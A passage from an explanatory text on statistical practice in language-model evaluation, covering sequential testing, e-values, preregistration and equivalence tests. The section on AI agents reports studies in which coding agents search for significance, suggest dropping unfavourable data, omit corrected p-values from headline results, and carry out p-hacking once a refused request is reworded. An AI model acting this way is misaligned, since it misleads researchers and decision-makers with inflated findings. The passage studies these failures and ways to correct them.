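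The team can use the new questions for only one such test. If A fails and the team tests a revised version on the same questions, it is again choosing variants by their scores and needs another fresh set to confirm the result.

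## Can you stop or extend an experiment after looking at the results?

Suppose model A leads model B by 2 points after 1,000 questions, with a p-value of about 0.09. The researcher adds 100 questions, tests again, and repeats this until the p-value falls below 0.05. The larger sample increases power, but the repeated testing raises the false positive rate above 5%. The researcher would have stopped and claimed a win if the first p-value had been below 0.05, so the first test already used up the 5%, and every later test adds to it. According to *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*, researchers often think of adding data this way as a legitimate way to increase power.

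Suppose the models are equally good and the 80–60 split was luck. For A's lead to be significant after another 1,000 questions, A needs only about 13 more wins than B on the new questions, because it keeps its earlier lead of 20. That happens by chance about one time in seven.

According to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978), researchers who check the p-value at equal intervals and stop as soon as it falls below 0.05 have an overall false positive rate of 8% with two checks, 14% with five, 19% with ten, 37% with 100 and 53% with 1,000. With no limit on the number of checks, the rate is 100%.

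The false positive rate rises slowly because successive tests share data. Five tests on separate data would give at least one false positive 23% of the time, rather than 14%. The correlation between the test statistics after n and m questions is √(n/m), where m is the larger number. Between 1,000 and 1,100 questions the correlation is 0.95, so the second test adds little risk of a false positive. Between 1,000 and 100,000 it is only 0.1, so the later test adds nearly a full 5% chance of its own. Someone who can keep multiplying the sample by 100 can run an unlimited number of nearly independent tests, and one of them eventually gives a false positive.

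*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that peeking also makes real differences more likely to reach significance, so its net effect on replication is not obvious. The methods below keep much of that benefit while limiting the false positive rate to 5%.

Software has made it very easy to check an experiment's results repeatedly. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, describe an AI agent that helps Meta's staff analyse product experiments. In some sessions, the agent suggested ways to make results significant, such as removing unfavourable days. The team now audits sessions for such suggestions, and for requests to extend an experiment after seeing its results.

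### A fixed number of looks

In a group-sequential design, researchers choose the number of looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each one. Pocock's version uses the same threshold every time. This table compares it with a single test, for an experiment with 90% power to detect a chosen effect:

| Planned looks | Threshold at each look | Largest possible sample | Average sample if the effect is real |
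|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.0294 | 110% | 78% |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 121% | 69% |
| 10 | 0.0106 | 127% | 67% |
| 20 | 0.0075 | 133% | 67% |

A single test with 90% power to detect a 2-point gap between A and B takes about 3,670 questions. With five looks, the team would test after every 885 questions, up to a maximum of about 4,420. If A's true lead is 2 points, they would use about 2,510 questions on average. A would need a lead of 3.0 points to win at the first look and 1.4 points at the last. Most of the saving comes from going from one look to two, and Pocock saw little reason to plan more than five.

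Under Pocock's rule with five planned looks, a p-value between 0.0158 and 0.05 at the last look does not count as significant, which can be awkward. In a lymphoma trial that Pocock used as an example, 31 of 59 patients responded to one drug combination and 23 of 67 to another. The p-value was 0.04, so the difference was not significant under a five-look plan.

O'Brien and Fleming's p-value thresholds start very strict and loosen with each look at the data. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of a biostatistics course, lists them for five looks as 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.0085, 0.0228 and 0.0417. An experiment will rarely stop at the first look, but the last threshold is close to 0.05.

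Researchers do not have to look at the data exactly on schedule. Lan and DeMets introduced alpha spending functions in 1983, which set how much of the 5% false positive rate researchers may have used by the time a given share of the data is in. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter by Lakens, describes a study that planned its first look after 66 of 198 participants but took it after 76. The delay raises the first p-value threshold from 0.0226 to 0.0253 and slightly lowers the later ones. The same calculation works for a study that collects slightly more data than planned. It does not work for a researcher who adds a look because the last p-value was close to 0.05, since the timing must not depend on the results.

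A researcher who has already tested A and B at the 5% level can limit the increase in false positives by requiring a much smaller p-value the second time. If they add 1,000 questions and accept only a p-value below 0.01, the overall false positive rate is at most 5% + 1% = 6%. In the reinforcement learning study that found nothing significant with five seeds, and then p-values below 0.002 with fifteen, the false positive rate for each comparison is at most 5% + 0.2% = 5.2%, even if the first result prompted the extra runs.

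### When looking early pays off

Whether looking early saves data on average depends on how likely a real effect is. According to *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, Pocock's design with three looks takes 14% more data on average than a single test if there is no effect, and 28% less if the effect is as large as planned. If those are the only two possibilities, the design saves data on average when the chance of a real effect is above one third. O'Brien and Fleming's design takes 1% more data if there is no effect and 20% less if the effect is as large as planned, so it saves data on average when that chance is above about 6%. It is the better default for a team that tests many ideas and expects most of them to fail.

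A team can also plan to stop when success has become unlikely, which statisticians call stopping for futility. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, explain that this does not increase false positives but does reduce power. One common rule is to stop when the chance of a significant final result falls below 10% to 20%, but that chance depends on what the team assumes about the remaining data. Suppose the team planned 2,740 questions and the models are tied after 1,000. The chance of a significant final result is still about 41% if model A is really 2 points better, but about 1% if the models are equal. The team therefore needs to choose the assumption before it looks at the results.

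Stopping early also exaggerates the effect, much as low power does. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulated experiments with up to ten looks at the data and a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations. The experiments that reached significance gave an average estimate of 0.53.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

E-values let researchers look at the results as often as they like without planning how many times. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) defines an e-value as a nonnegative number, calculated from the data, that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. One way to get an e-value is to start with $1, bet against the null hypothesis, and count the money left.

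Suppose the researcher expected A to be better before the experiment. Before seeing the result of each discordant question, they stake 20% of their money on A, and a correct bet wins as much as the stake. Each win multiplies the money by 1.2 and each loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the models are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely, and the average multiplier is 1. If A wins four of the first five discordant questions, the researcher has

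1.2 × 1.2 × 0.8 × 1.2 × 1.2 = $1.66

After all 140 discordant questions, with 80 wins and 60 losses, they have 1.2⁸⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰, or $3.31. The e-value is therefore 3.31.

The researcher can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the initial $1 grows to $20, which is 1 divided by 0.05. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair, so the researcher will have at most $1 on average whatever rule they use for quitting. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most one in 20. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds however often the researcher looks at the data.

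With $3.31, the researcher cannot reject the null hypothesis but can keep adding questions. If A continues to win four out of every seven discordant questions, the money will reach the $20 needed to reject after about 2,500 questions in total. Another team could test the models on new questions and multiply its e-value by 3.31. If its e-value were 7, the product would be about 23, enough to reject.

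The size of the stake matters a lot. Staking one seventh of the money each time would have produced $4.19, the most that any fixed fraction could have made from these results, while staking half would have left about a hundredth of a cent. The researcher may change the stake if each new stake depends only on earlier results, as in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026). Choosing the stake after seeing the 80–60 split would invalidate the result. Switching to e-values because the p-value was 0.09 would also invalidate it, since the researcher would have accepted a p-value below 0.05 and is now taking a second chance at significance.

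*E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) warns that having a separate e-value for each sample size doesn't automatically let you stop at any time. You can stop at any time if you use a running product of bets like the one above.

### Intervals that hold at every sample size

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value only if the researcher chose the sample size without looking at the results. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one computed after each question, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The researcher can therefore stop whenever the interval is narrow enough.

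*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses betting to build a confidence interval that stays valid however often you check the results. Each possible accuracy has a hypothetical bettor who starts with $1 and bets that this value is wrong. The bettor against the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, while those against other values tend to get rich. The interval consists of the values whose bettors have never reached $20.

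For the difference between two models on many questions, a common approximation extends the interval on either side of the estimate by

SE × √((1 + m/n) × (ln(1 + n/m) + 6.0))

where SE is the standard error after n questions and m is a number the researcher chooses beforehand. Setting m to 126 makes the interval about as narrow as possible at 1,000 questions. If A's lead stayed at 2.0 points as the experiment grew, the intervals would be:

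| Questions | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.3 to 4.3 | −1.6 to 5.6 |
| 4,000 | 0.8 to 3.2 | 0.2 to 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 to 2.7 | 0.8 to 3.2 |

### The price of looking at any time

Kotawala, who measured whether leaderboards are large enough to support the gaps they show, also calculated how much evidence is lost when you can look at the results at any time. The method splits the starting money equally among 98 bettors, each assuming that A wins a different share of the discordant questions, from 1% to 99%, so nobody has to guess how much to bet or which model is better. For the 80–60 split, the bettors end with only $0.44 of the original $1.

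On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala's method needs 2.15 times as many questions as a single test for the same power. At that rate, comparing A and B would take about 5,900 questions instead of 2,740. In simulations based on two real pairs of models, the sequential test stopped after an average of 1.84 to 2.32 times as many questions as a single test needs.

Because a sequential test needs more questions, five of the nine neighbouring pairs in the MMLU-Pro top ten are unresolved instead of four. The additional pair, ranked fifth and sixth, differs by 1.9 points, and an ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.00006. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power takes 5,787 questions with a single test and about 12,400 with the sequential test, and the benchmark has 12,032. The pair therefore misses the power target, but the sequential test still finds a significant difference. One model was right on 1,680 questions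 that the other got wrong, and the reverse happened on 1,454. Putting those counts into Kotawala's formula gives an e-value of about 79, well above the threshold of 20, although Kotawala writes that the data for this pair fails to cross it.

A sequential test that needs 2.15 times as many questions as a fixed-sample test is still worth using when the true gap is much larger than the one the team planned for. The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so the sequential test saves questions once the true gap is about 1.5 times the planned one. A team that planned for a gap of 2 points would save questions if A's lead were 3 points or more. If the team knows the largest sample it can collect, a group-sequential design needs fewer questions. E-values are better suited to public leaderboards, where data collection has no planned end.

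### Sequential tests of language models

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to results from the Open VLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that process images and text. It compared 1,000 pairs from the top 50 models, starting with 600 examples and adding 100 at a time. When two models differed by more than 2 points, stopping early usually saved at least 60% of the 14,400 examples. Pairs that differed by less than 1.2 points typically needed all 14,400.

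The sequential method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. This comparison favours the sequential method because it could use up to twelve times as many examples on a hard pair, but it does show the advantage of using few examples on easy pairs and more on close ones. Arviv and colleagues did not correct for the number of pairs.

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used e-values to test claims about how language models work internally. A typical claim was that some set of at most three attention heads (components that move information between words) carries the answer to a task on more than 90% of prompts. To test a set, they replaced its outputs with those from a prompt that had a different answer and checked whether the model switched to that answer. The claim passed when the combined evidence for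 the candidate sets reached 20.

The researchers registered each claim with a predicted number of interventions before running the test on seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Of the 223 claims, 220 passed, each after 32 to about 45,000 interventions. The number of interventions was within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the claims that passed, and every set that passed also cleared its threshold on separate prompts.

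The number of interventions needed varies so much because it depends on how far the true success rate is from the threshold. By their formula, showing that a set's success rate exceeds 90% takes at least 180 interventions on average if the true rate is 95%, and at least 5,200 if it is 91%.

He and colleagues also checked what happens when researchers test many candidate sets on the same prompts and accept the claim if any set scores above the threshold. In six small models, when a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method still accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The e-value method made no such errors in 3,600 attempts. Much of the difference comes from picking the best of hundreds of candidates, so a single test corrected for the number of candidates would also have avoided most of the errors. But the team would have had to choose the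 number of prompts in advance, without knowing whether it needed 180 or 5,200.

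## Does it help to fix the analysis in advance?

He and colleagues wrote down each of their claims about language models before testing it, a practice called preregistration. Before they have any results, researchers record the hypothesis, data, measure, test, sample size and rules for excluding data, and post the plan on a website that dates it.

Preregistration is increasingly common in medicine and psychology but rare in machine learning. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) searched the main archive of papers on language processing and found four that mentioned preregistration, only two of which shared a plan of their own.

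A dated plan also settles how many comparisons the researchers have to correct for. If it names one test, the number is one.

### A plan for A and B

Suppose the team behind model A wants to confirm its lead over B on new questions. Its plan could follow the short form on AsPredicted, one of the websites that date such plans:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data so far | Both models have answered 1,000 questions, which suggested the hypothesis. Neither has seen the new ones. |
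| Hypothesis | A is more accurate than B on English multiple-choice exams. A lead of 2 points would matter. |
| Measure | Share of correct answers, with one answer per question at temperature 1. The plan includes the script that extracts the answers. |
| Test | Two-sided McNemar test, mid-p version, at the 5% level, with a 95% confidence interval for the lead |
| Sample size | 2,740 new questions, with no look at the results before the end |
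| Exclusions | Questions with a faulty answer key, picked out by someone who has not seen the models' answers |
| Unreadable answers | Someone who doesn't know which model wrote the answer marks it by hand. |
| Exploratory | Scores by subject |

If the models again disagree on 14% of questions, the confidence interval will extend 1.4 points either side of the observed lead. A lead above 1.4 points would be significant, and a lead below 0.6 would rule out the 2-point lead that matters. A lead in between would be inconclusive. The team knows this before it collects any answers, so it can't claim afterwards that it had predicted a 1-point lead.

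Van Miltenburg and colleagues allow changes to the plan. If the company that runs model B withdrew it halfway through, the team could substitute another model, as long as they reported the change and the reason in the paper.

### Does preregistration suit machine learning?

Preregistration could do the most good if journals reviewed plans instead of results. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the experiment, and the journal promises to publish the paper if the researchers follow it. A method that fails is then as publishable as one that works, so the researchers have less reason to try twenty variants and report only the best. Reviewers can also notice a missing baseline before the team uses its computing budget. In 2021, Van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no language processing journal that offered registered reports.

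Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, present the objections to preregistration as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One objection is that a machine learning team can often run its whole experiment on a public benchmark in an afternoon, register the hypothesis that worked and then run the experiment again. The date on the plan would be genuine, but the team would already know the result. In medicine, doctors register a trial before the first patient joins, when nobody can know the outcome.

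The team could avoid this by registering before anyone collects the data, but few papers in the field introduce new data. The dialogue's defender of preregistration replies that it would be good to push researchers towards new test sets. That seems right, since a new test set protects against the winner's curse, and a plan also stops the team from choosing the analysis after seeing the results. A plan offers much weaker protection on a benchmark that researchers have used for years.

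Another objection is that much good research has no hypothesis to register. In 2019, researchers studying a multilingual language model found that it could transfer knowledge between languages, even ones with different scripts, and did so best between languages with similar structure. They could hardly have predicted which patterns would matter. Supporters of preregistration exempt such exploratory work, but if reviewers come to trust registered papers more, supervisors may steer students towards safe predictions. Some shift in that direction would probably be acceptable if Herrmann and colleagues are right that most of the field's work is exploratory but presented as confirmatory.

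Strict analysis plans could also encourage worse behaviour than they prevent. In the dialogue's example, Ann and Bob both expect the same method to win. Ann finds that a rival wins and publishes that, pretending she expected it. Bob keeps adding datasets until the method he expected to win does. Ann's paper does less harm, and a rule against changing her hypothesis might tempt her to do what Bob did. The remedy is to let Ann report her finding openly as exploratory.

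The two sides also disagree about flag-planting, which is rushing out a paper to be first. Van Miltenburg and colleagues expect registered reports to reduce it, because a team with an accepted plan can take its time. Søgaard and colleagues warn that preregistration may increase it, because a group could claim many ideas by writing plans, which take far less work than studies.

There is little evidence to settle these arguments. Søgaard and colleagues noted that workshops on preregistration at two major conferences, ICCV 2019 and NeurIPS 2021, had apparently not yet led to publications or changed practice, although papers had been promised from the second. They did not report how many registered predictions came true.

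### When an AI agent does the analysis

Coding agents now let analysts try another analysis with almost no effort. An agent that analyses a benchmark has to choose which questions to exclude, which metric to use and how to group the results. Most studies of how agents make such choices have used data from the social sciences.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested whether prior beliefs bias an agent's analysis of four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Each agent (Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6) received the data, an instruction to analyse it rigorously and a paragraph stating a belief on one side of the dispute. Twenty agents per side each tried 100 analyses in ten rounds and chose one to report.

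On immigration, the two sides' average estimates differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. The sides still differed by 0.008 after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to attitudes.

The anti-immigration and pro-immigration agents got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results then diverged. When the first estimates were negative, an anti-immigration agent treated them as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries and adjusted for those differences. Reviewers would rarely have objected to either choice. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports. Human experts checked 40 of the reports, and a majority approved 31. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

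Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked the same immigration question and got a different answer. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each. A prompt that stated an anti-immigration belief changed the agents' methods but not their verdicts or average estimates.

When Claude Code was explicitly told to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, its estimates hardly changed, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. Claude Code had left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. If such a rule had been registered in advance, the omission would have been obvious.

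Newer models probably explain much of the disagreement about the effect of assigned beliefs. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, reran the immigration experiment with Miao and colleagues' prompts. With Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. With two newer models, Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief.

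Newer models still search for significance when a user wants a striking result. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of a job support programme that had no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured twice, and asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 gave a significant result in 54% of its reports, Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. Testing 18 independent outcomes once each would produce at least one false positive 60% of the time, so the rates above 60% suggest agents also searched through subgroups or model specifications. Three of the four agents usually corrected for the hundreds of tests they had run, but none gave the corrected p-value as its headline result.

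Agents can also disagree without any pressure to find a particular result. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test the same six hypotheses on the same stock market data. The agents often chose different measures, and their estimates varied considerably.

Whether an agent refuses to search for significance depends on how the user asks. According to a summary on PyPI, an online library of Python software, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents in 640 sessions on data from four papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused when openly asked for significant results and called it misconduct, but carried out the search when the researchers reworded the request.

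Daley and colleagues saw something similar at Meta, where users sometimes succeeded by asking the company's agent whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect. They want product launch decisions to be based on metrics, success criteria and a duration fixed before the experiment.

### Registering for the next model

A researcher who uses a language model to label texts can try prompts until the labels support the claim. An ordinary preregistration can't rule this out, because the model and the texts were already available before the researcher registered the analysis. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a model that hasn't been released yet. The researcher settles the prompt and settings on current models, then registers them along with a rule for which future models qualify. Only the analysis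 run with the first qualifying model released afterwards counts. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the average wait for a qualifying model would have been 14.5 days.

Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations (combinations of prompt and settings) on 20 models, in two tasks with known answers. In one, the models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and presumably none were. In the other, the models compared 100 people's food diaries for two consecutive days, and neither day tended to be lower in calories. A configuration counted as a successful hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or picked the second day as lower in calories in at least 53% of the pairs.

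On the next model released, 17 of the 23 hacks on reviews (74%) and 32 of the 44 on diaries (73%) failed. Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment in March 2026, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on the next one.

The diary result mostly reflects chance. A model that guessed at random would reach 53% on 100 pairs about 31% of the time, so most lucky configurations would fail on a second try with any model. In the published results, 27% of the hacks worked again on the next model, while 24% of all usable results reached the threshold. Only two of the 184 results reached 59%, the level Thomas and colleagues give for significance in a one-sided test, so the experiment provides little evidence about hacks strong enough to produce a significant result.

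The reviews provide better evidence, because any AI label on them is an error. Hacks worked again 26% of the time, about twice the 12% rate for all configurations, so some prompts mislead more than one model. Four of the six hacks that worked again asked the model about ten reviews at once.

The method also assumes that the researcher can vary only how the model is used. If the researcher picked a sample of texts that happens to favour the claim, that sample will probably favour it on the next model too. With a new release every two weeks, someone could also register a different prompt each time and publish the one that worked. Readers would not notice, because registration sites let researchers keep plans private.

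The team can't replace A or B in the protocol, since the claim is about those two models. But if a language model grades their answers, the team could register that model's next release as the grader.

### Replaying the agent

Miao and colleagues instead let the agent explore and then measure how selective it was. They propose an "m-value", the share of defensible analyses of the same data that give a result at least as extreme as the reported one, doubled to cover both directions. They estimate it by having agents with varied beliefs generate thousands of analyses. A low m-value means that a result is unusual among those analyses, not that the data fail to support it, and the value depends on which beliefs the researchers assign to the agents.

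Gunsilius and colleagues correct the p-value itself. Their method, selective replay, uses the fact that a researcher can reset an agent and run it again:

1. Run the agent on the full data. Keep its reported p-value, p, and the code for the analysis it chose.
2. Draw many random subsamples, each perhaps a tenth of the data, without repeating any observation.
3. Run the saved code on every subsample. Call a subsample favourable if its p-value is p or lower, and unfavourable otherwise.
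4. Run the reset agent, with the original prompt, on subsamples of both kinds. Record how often it chooses the same analysis: a₁ is the share for favourable subsamples and a₀ the share for unfavourable ones.
5. Calculate the corrected p-value:

p a₁ / (p a₁ + (1 − p) a₀)

If the null hypothesis is true, a fresh dataset is favourable with probability p. The formula therefore gives the probability that a dataset is favourable, given that the agent chose this analysis for it. This corrected p-value equals p if the agent chooses the analysis equally often on favourable and unfavourable data, and 1 if it chooses the analysis only on favourable data.

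Gunsilius and colleagues applied this to the survey of 410 fast-food restaurants from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 paper on a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage. They asked GPT-6-Luna for the most statistically compelling finding, and it reported that the rise had increased employment, with a p-value of 0.025. In about 3,000 replays, it chose the same analysis on 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of unfavourable ones. Correcting for this difference raised the p-value to 0.043. After allowing for the limited number of replays, the upper bound on the p-value was 0.052, so the result was no longer significant.

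A correction based on the agent's own count of its tests would have been much harsher. GPT-6.1-Sol, given the same task, counted 26 analyses and applied Holm's correction, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Replay gave a p-value of 0.053. But GPT-6.1-Sol's count ranged from 6 to 194 when it repeated the task on subsamples, so the size of the correction depended heavily on the run.

In the simulated trials with no real effects, replaying each analysis 640 times cut GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. On data from three published studies, altered so that the treatment could not have had an effect, the rate fell from 97% to 5.9%.

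Fixing the analysis in advance still detected more real effects than replay did. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test of employment chosen beforehand detected the effect 79% of the time, compared with 49% for replay. With an effect of 9.6 points, the rates were 99% and 88%. The fixed test had the advantage of measuring the outcome that the programme changed, which a researcher may not know in advance.

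Selective replay rests on several assumptions:

- **The agent often repeats its choice.** With the open-ended prompt, GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis again on only 10% of favourable subsamples and 0.3% of unfavourable ones. In 19 of 99 cases it never did, and the method gave no estimate. Correction is therefore hardest where the agent has the most freedom.
- **The agent is as selective on small samples as on the full data.** This could fail if some outcomes have real effects that are visible in 2,000 people but not in 200, and more replays would not help. The tests of false positives set every effect to zero, which avoids the problem. In the tests with real effects, the agent picked an outcome with no effect 13 times, and the published rates imply that replay rejected none of those false findings. Thirteen cases are too few to settle the matter.
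- **The agent reports its analysis accurately.** It also has to recognise when two runs made the same choice. For the restaurant data, a stronger model checked these matches.
- **The user writes the prompt without seeing the data.** A user who reads the result and asks for another analysis, as some at Meta did, adds a choice that nobody can replay.

At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 640 replays would cost about $1,100. New data can be cheaper. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a method that logs every step of an agent's search and then evaluates the result on data withheld from the agent. The team comparing A and B could let an agent explore the first 1,000 questions freely, register the one analysis it chooses, and run that analysis once on the 2,740 new questions.

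## What can a result that is not significant show?

Researchers who find no significant difference often conclude that there is none. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal. Almost all of them based that conclusion on a nonsignificant result alone.

Model A's 2-point lead on the original 1,000 questions was not significant either, but this doesn't show that A and B are equally good. It does rule some claims out. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from −0.3 to 4.3 points:

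| Claim | Leads that fit the claim | What the interval shows |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | Anything above 0 | Not refuted, because leads from 0 to 4.3 are still possible |
| A is at least 5 points better | 5 or more | Refuted |
| A and B are equally good | Exactly 0 | Neither refuted nor shown |

An interval refutes a claim when it excludes every effect that fits the claim, because a 95% interval contains all the values that a two-sided test at the 5% level would not reject. If A's true lead were 5 points, the observed lead of 2.0 would be 2.5 standard errors below that, with a p-value of 0.011, so the test rejects a lead of 5. It also rejects larger leads, which are even further from the data. If A were at least 5 points better, an experiment would wrongly refute that claim at most 2.5% of the time.

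The data support a claim when every value in the confidence interval fits it. No interval can support the claim that A and B are equally good, because only a difference of zero fits that claim and every interval has some width. Researchers can only show that the difference is smaller than some margin.

### Testing whether a difference is small

Suppose B is much cheaper than A, and a company would switch to B if it lost less than 5 points of accuracy. The company needs to refute the claim that A is at least 5 points better. It can do this with a non-inferiority test, which checks that one option is not worse than another by more than a margin declared in advance.

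The test is one-sided, because the company won't mind if B is better. At the 5% level, it requires the estimate to be at least 1.645 standard errors inside the margin. A's lead plus 1.645 standard errors is 3.9 points, so the data rule out a loss of 4 points but not a loss of 3.

An equivalence test checks both directions. The usual method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. One tries to reject a lead of m points or more, and the other a deficit of m points or more:

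(d − m) / SE ≤ −1.645 and (d + m) / SE ≥ 1.645

Here d is the observed difference, SE is its standard error and m is the margin. The models count as equivalent only if both tests succeed, which happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and m. A 90% interval still keeps the false positive rate at 5%. If A's true lead were exactly m, the researcher could declare equivalence only if the test against m wrongly succeeded, which happens at most 5% of the time. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends the stricter 95% interval, which lowers the rate to 2.5%.

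Lakens points out that an equivalence test and an ordinary significance test can give four combinations of results. With a margin of 3 points and a disagreement rate of 14%, they look like this:

| Questions | A's lead | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significantly different? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 | −0.3 to 4.3 | 0.1 to 3.9 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | −0.5 to 0.9 | −0.4 to 0.8 | No | Yes |
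| 10,000 | 2.0 | 1.3 to 2.7 | 1.4 to 2.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 3.3 to 4.7 | 3.4 to 4.6 | Yes | No |

The first row is the result for A and B, and that experiment was too small to support a conclusion. The third row means that the difference is real but too small to matter.

On HellaSwag, two models from the leaderboards that Kotawala analysed differ by 0.46 points. The p-value is 0.049 or 0.054, depending on the version of McNemar's test, so the difference is significant at the 0.05 level under only one version. Either way, the 90% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8 points, so the models are equivalent within 1 point, which may be all a user choosing between them needs to know.

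### Choosing the margin

The conclusion depends on the margin, so researchers have to choose it before they see the data. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends tying it to something outside the experiment, such as an energy budget or a service agreement. Lakens suggests that researchers without such a basis use the smallest effect they have the resources to study. That is a poor fallback for benchmarks, because a team with only 100 questions could call two models equivalent when their true scores were 10 points apart.

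An equivalence test with a wide margin can find two scores equivalent even when they differ significantly. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points, the same tolerance it used to set the puzzles' difficulty, and found that 12 models performed equivalently in the two languages. For four of those models, a McNemar test also found a significant difference, of up to 4.8 points. The margin suits the question of whether the translated puzzles are about as hard as intended, but a Korean user choosing a model might care about a difference of 4.8 points.

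Researchers can also report the smallest margin at which their data would pass the test, so that readers can compare it with their own. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own computation, did this because its 11,000 trials would make even a trivial effect significant. For A and B, the smallest margin is 3.9 points. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) shows when such margins are valid. If the significance level is fixed in advance at 5%, the reported margin is a confidence limit, and the true difference exceeds it at most 5% of the time. It would be misleading to calculate 3.9 and then announce that the models passed a test with a 4-point margin. A similar Bayesian approach is to calculate the probability that the difference lies within the margin.

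### How many questions equivalence takes

Equivalence takes slightly more data than detecting a difference of the same size. If two models really are equally good, the number of questions needed is

n = (z_α + z_β/2)² × V / m²

where V is the variance of the difference on a single question, as in the formula for detecting a difference. For a one-sided 5% level, z_α is 1.645. With 80% power, the experiment fails 20% of the time. Those failures split evenly between estimates that are too high and estimates that are too low, so each side gets 10%, and z_β/2 is 1.28. Showing that A and B are within 2 points of each other would take about 3,000 questions, compared with 2,740 to detect a 2-point gap.

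Singh, whose study of compressed models appeared earlier, tabulates the number of questions needed for such claims. The MMLU entry for a 2-point margin is 2,164 questions, which assumes a typical disagreement rate of 14.0%, the same as for A and B. Singh's formula uses 0.84, the value for 80% power in a single test, instead of 1.28. The appendix deriving the formula explains why the significance level is one-sided, but not why the power term is. Lakens gives the formula with β/2, and Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, states that β/2 applies when the true difference is zero and β when it is not.

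With 2,164 questions, two equally good models would fail each one-sided test 20% of the time, so the power is 60%, not 80%. Every entry in the tables is too low by a factor of 1.39, so the MMLU figure becomes about 3,000. Certifying equivalence also takes more questions than detecting a difference at the same margin, not fewer, as Singh says.

The number of questions needed grows quickly if the models are not exactly equal. If A's true lead were 1 point, it would be only 1 point below the 2-point margin, and the team would need about 8,700 questions.

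### What claims of "no loss" leave out

Developers often compress a language model by storing its weights with less precision, so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. They then publish the compressed model with a phrase such as "negligible degradation", which is an equivalence claim.

Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original from public records of individual answers. The models had between 1.3 billion and 405 billion parameters. The median difference in accuracy was 2.2 points, but the median share of questions that one model got right and the other got wrong was 12.0%. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, and in 128 of those the models were still right on different questions. In one extreme case, on a test of 198 geography questions, the compressed model got 34 wrong that the original had got right, and got 34 right that the original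 had got wrong.

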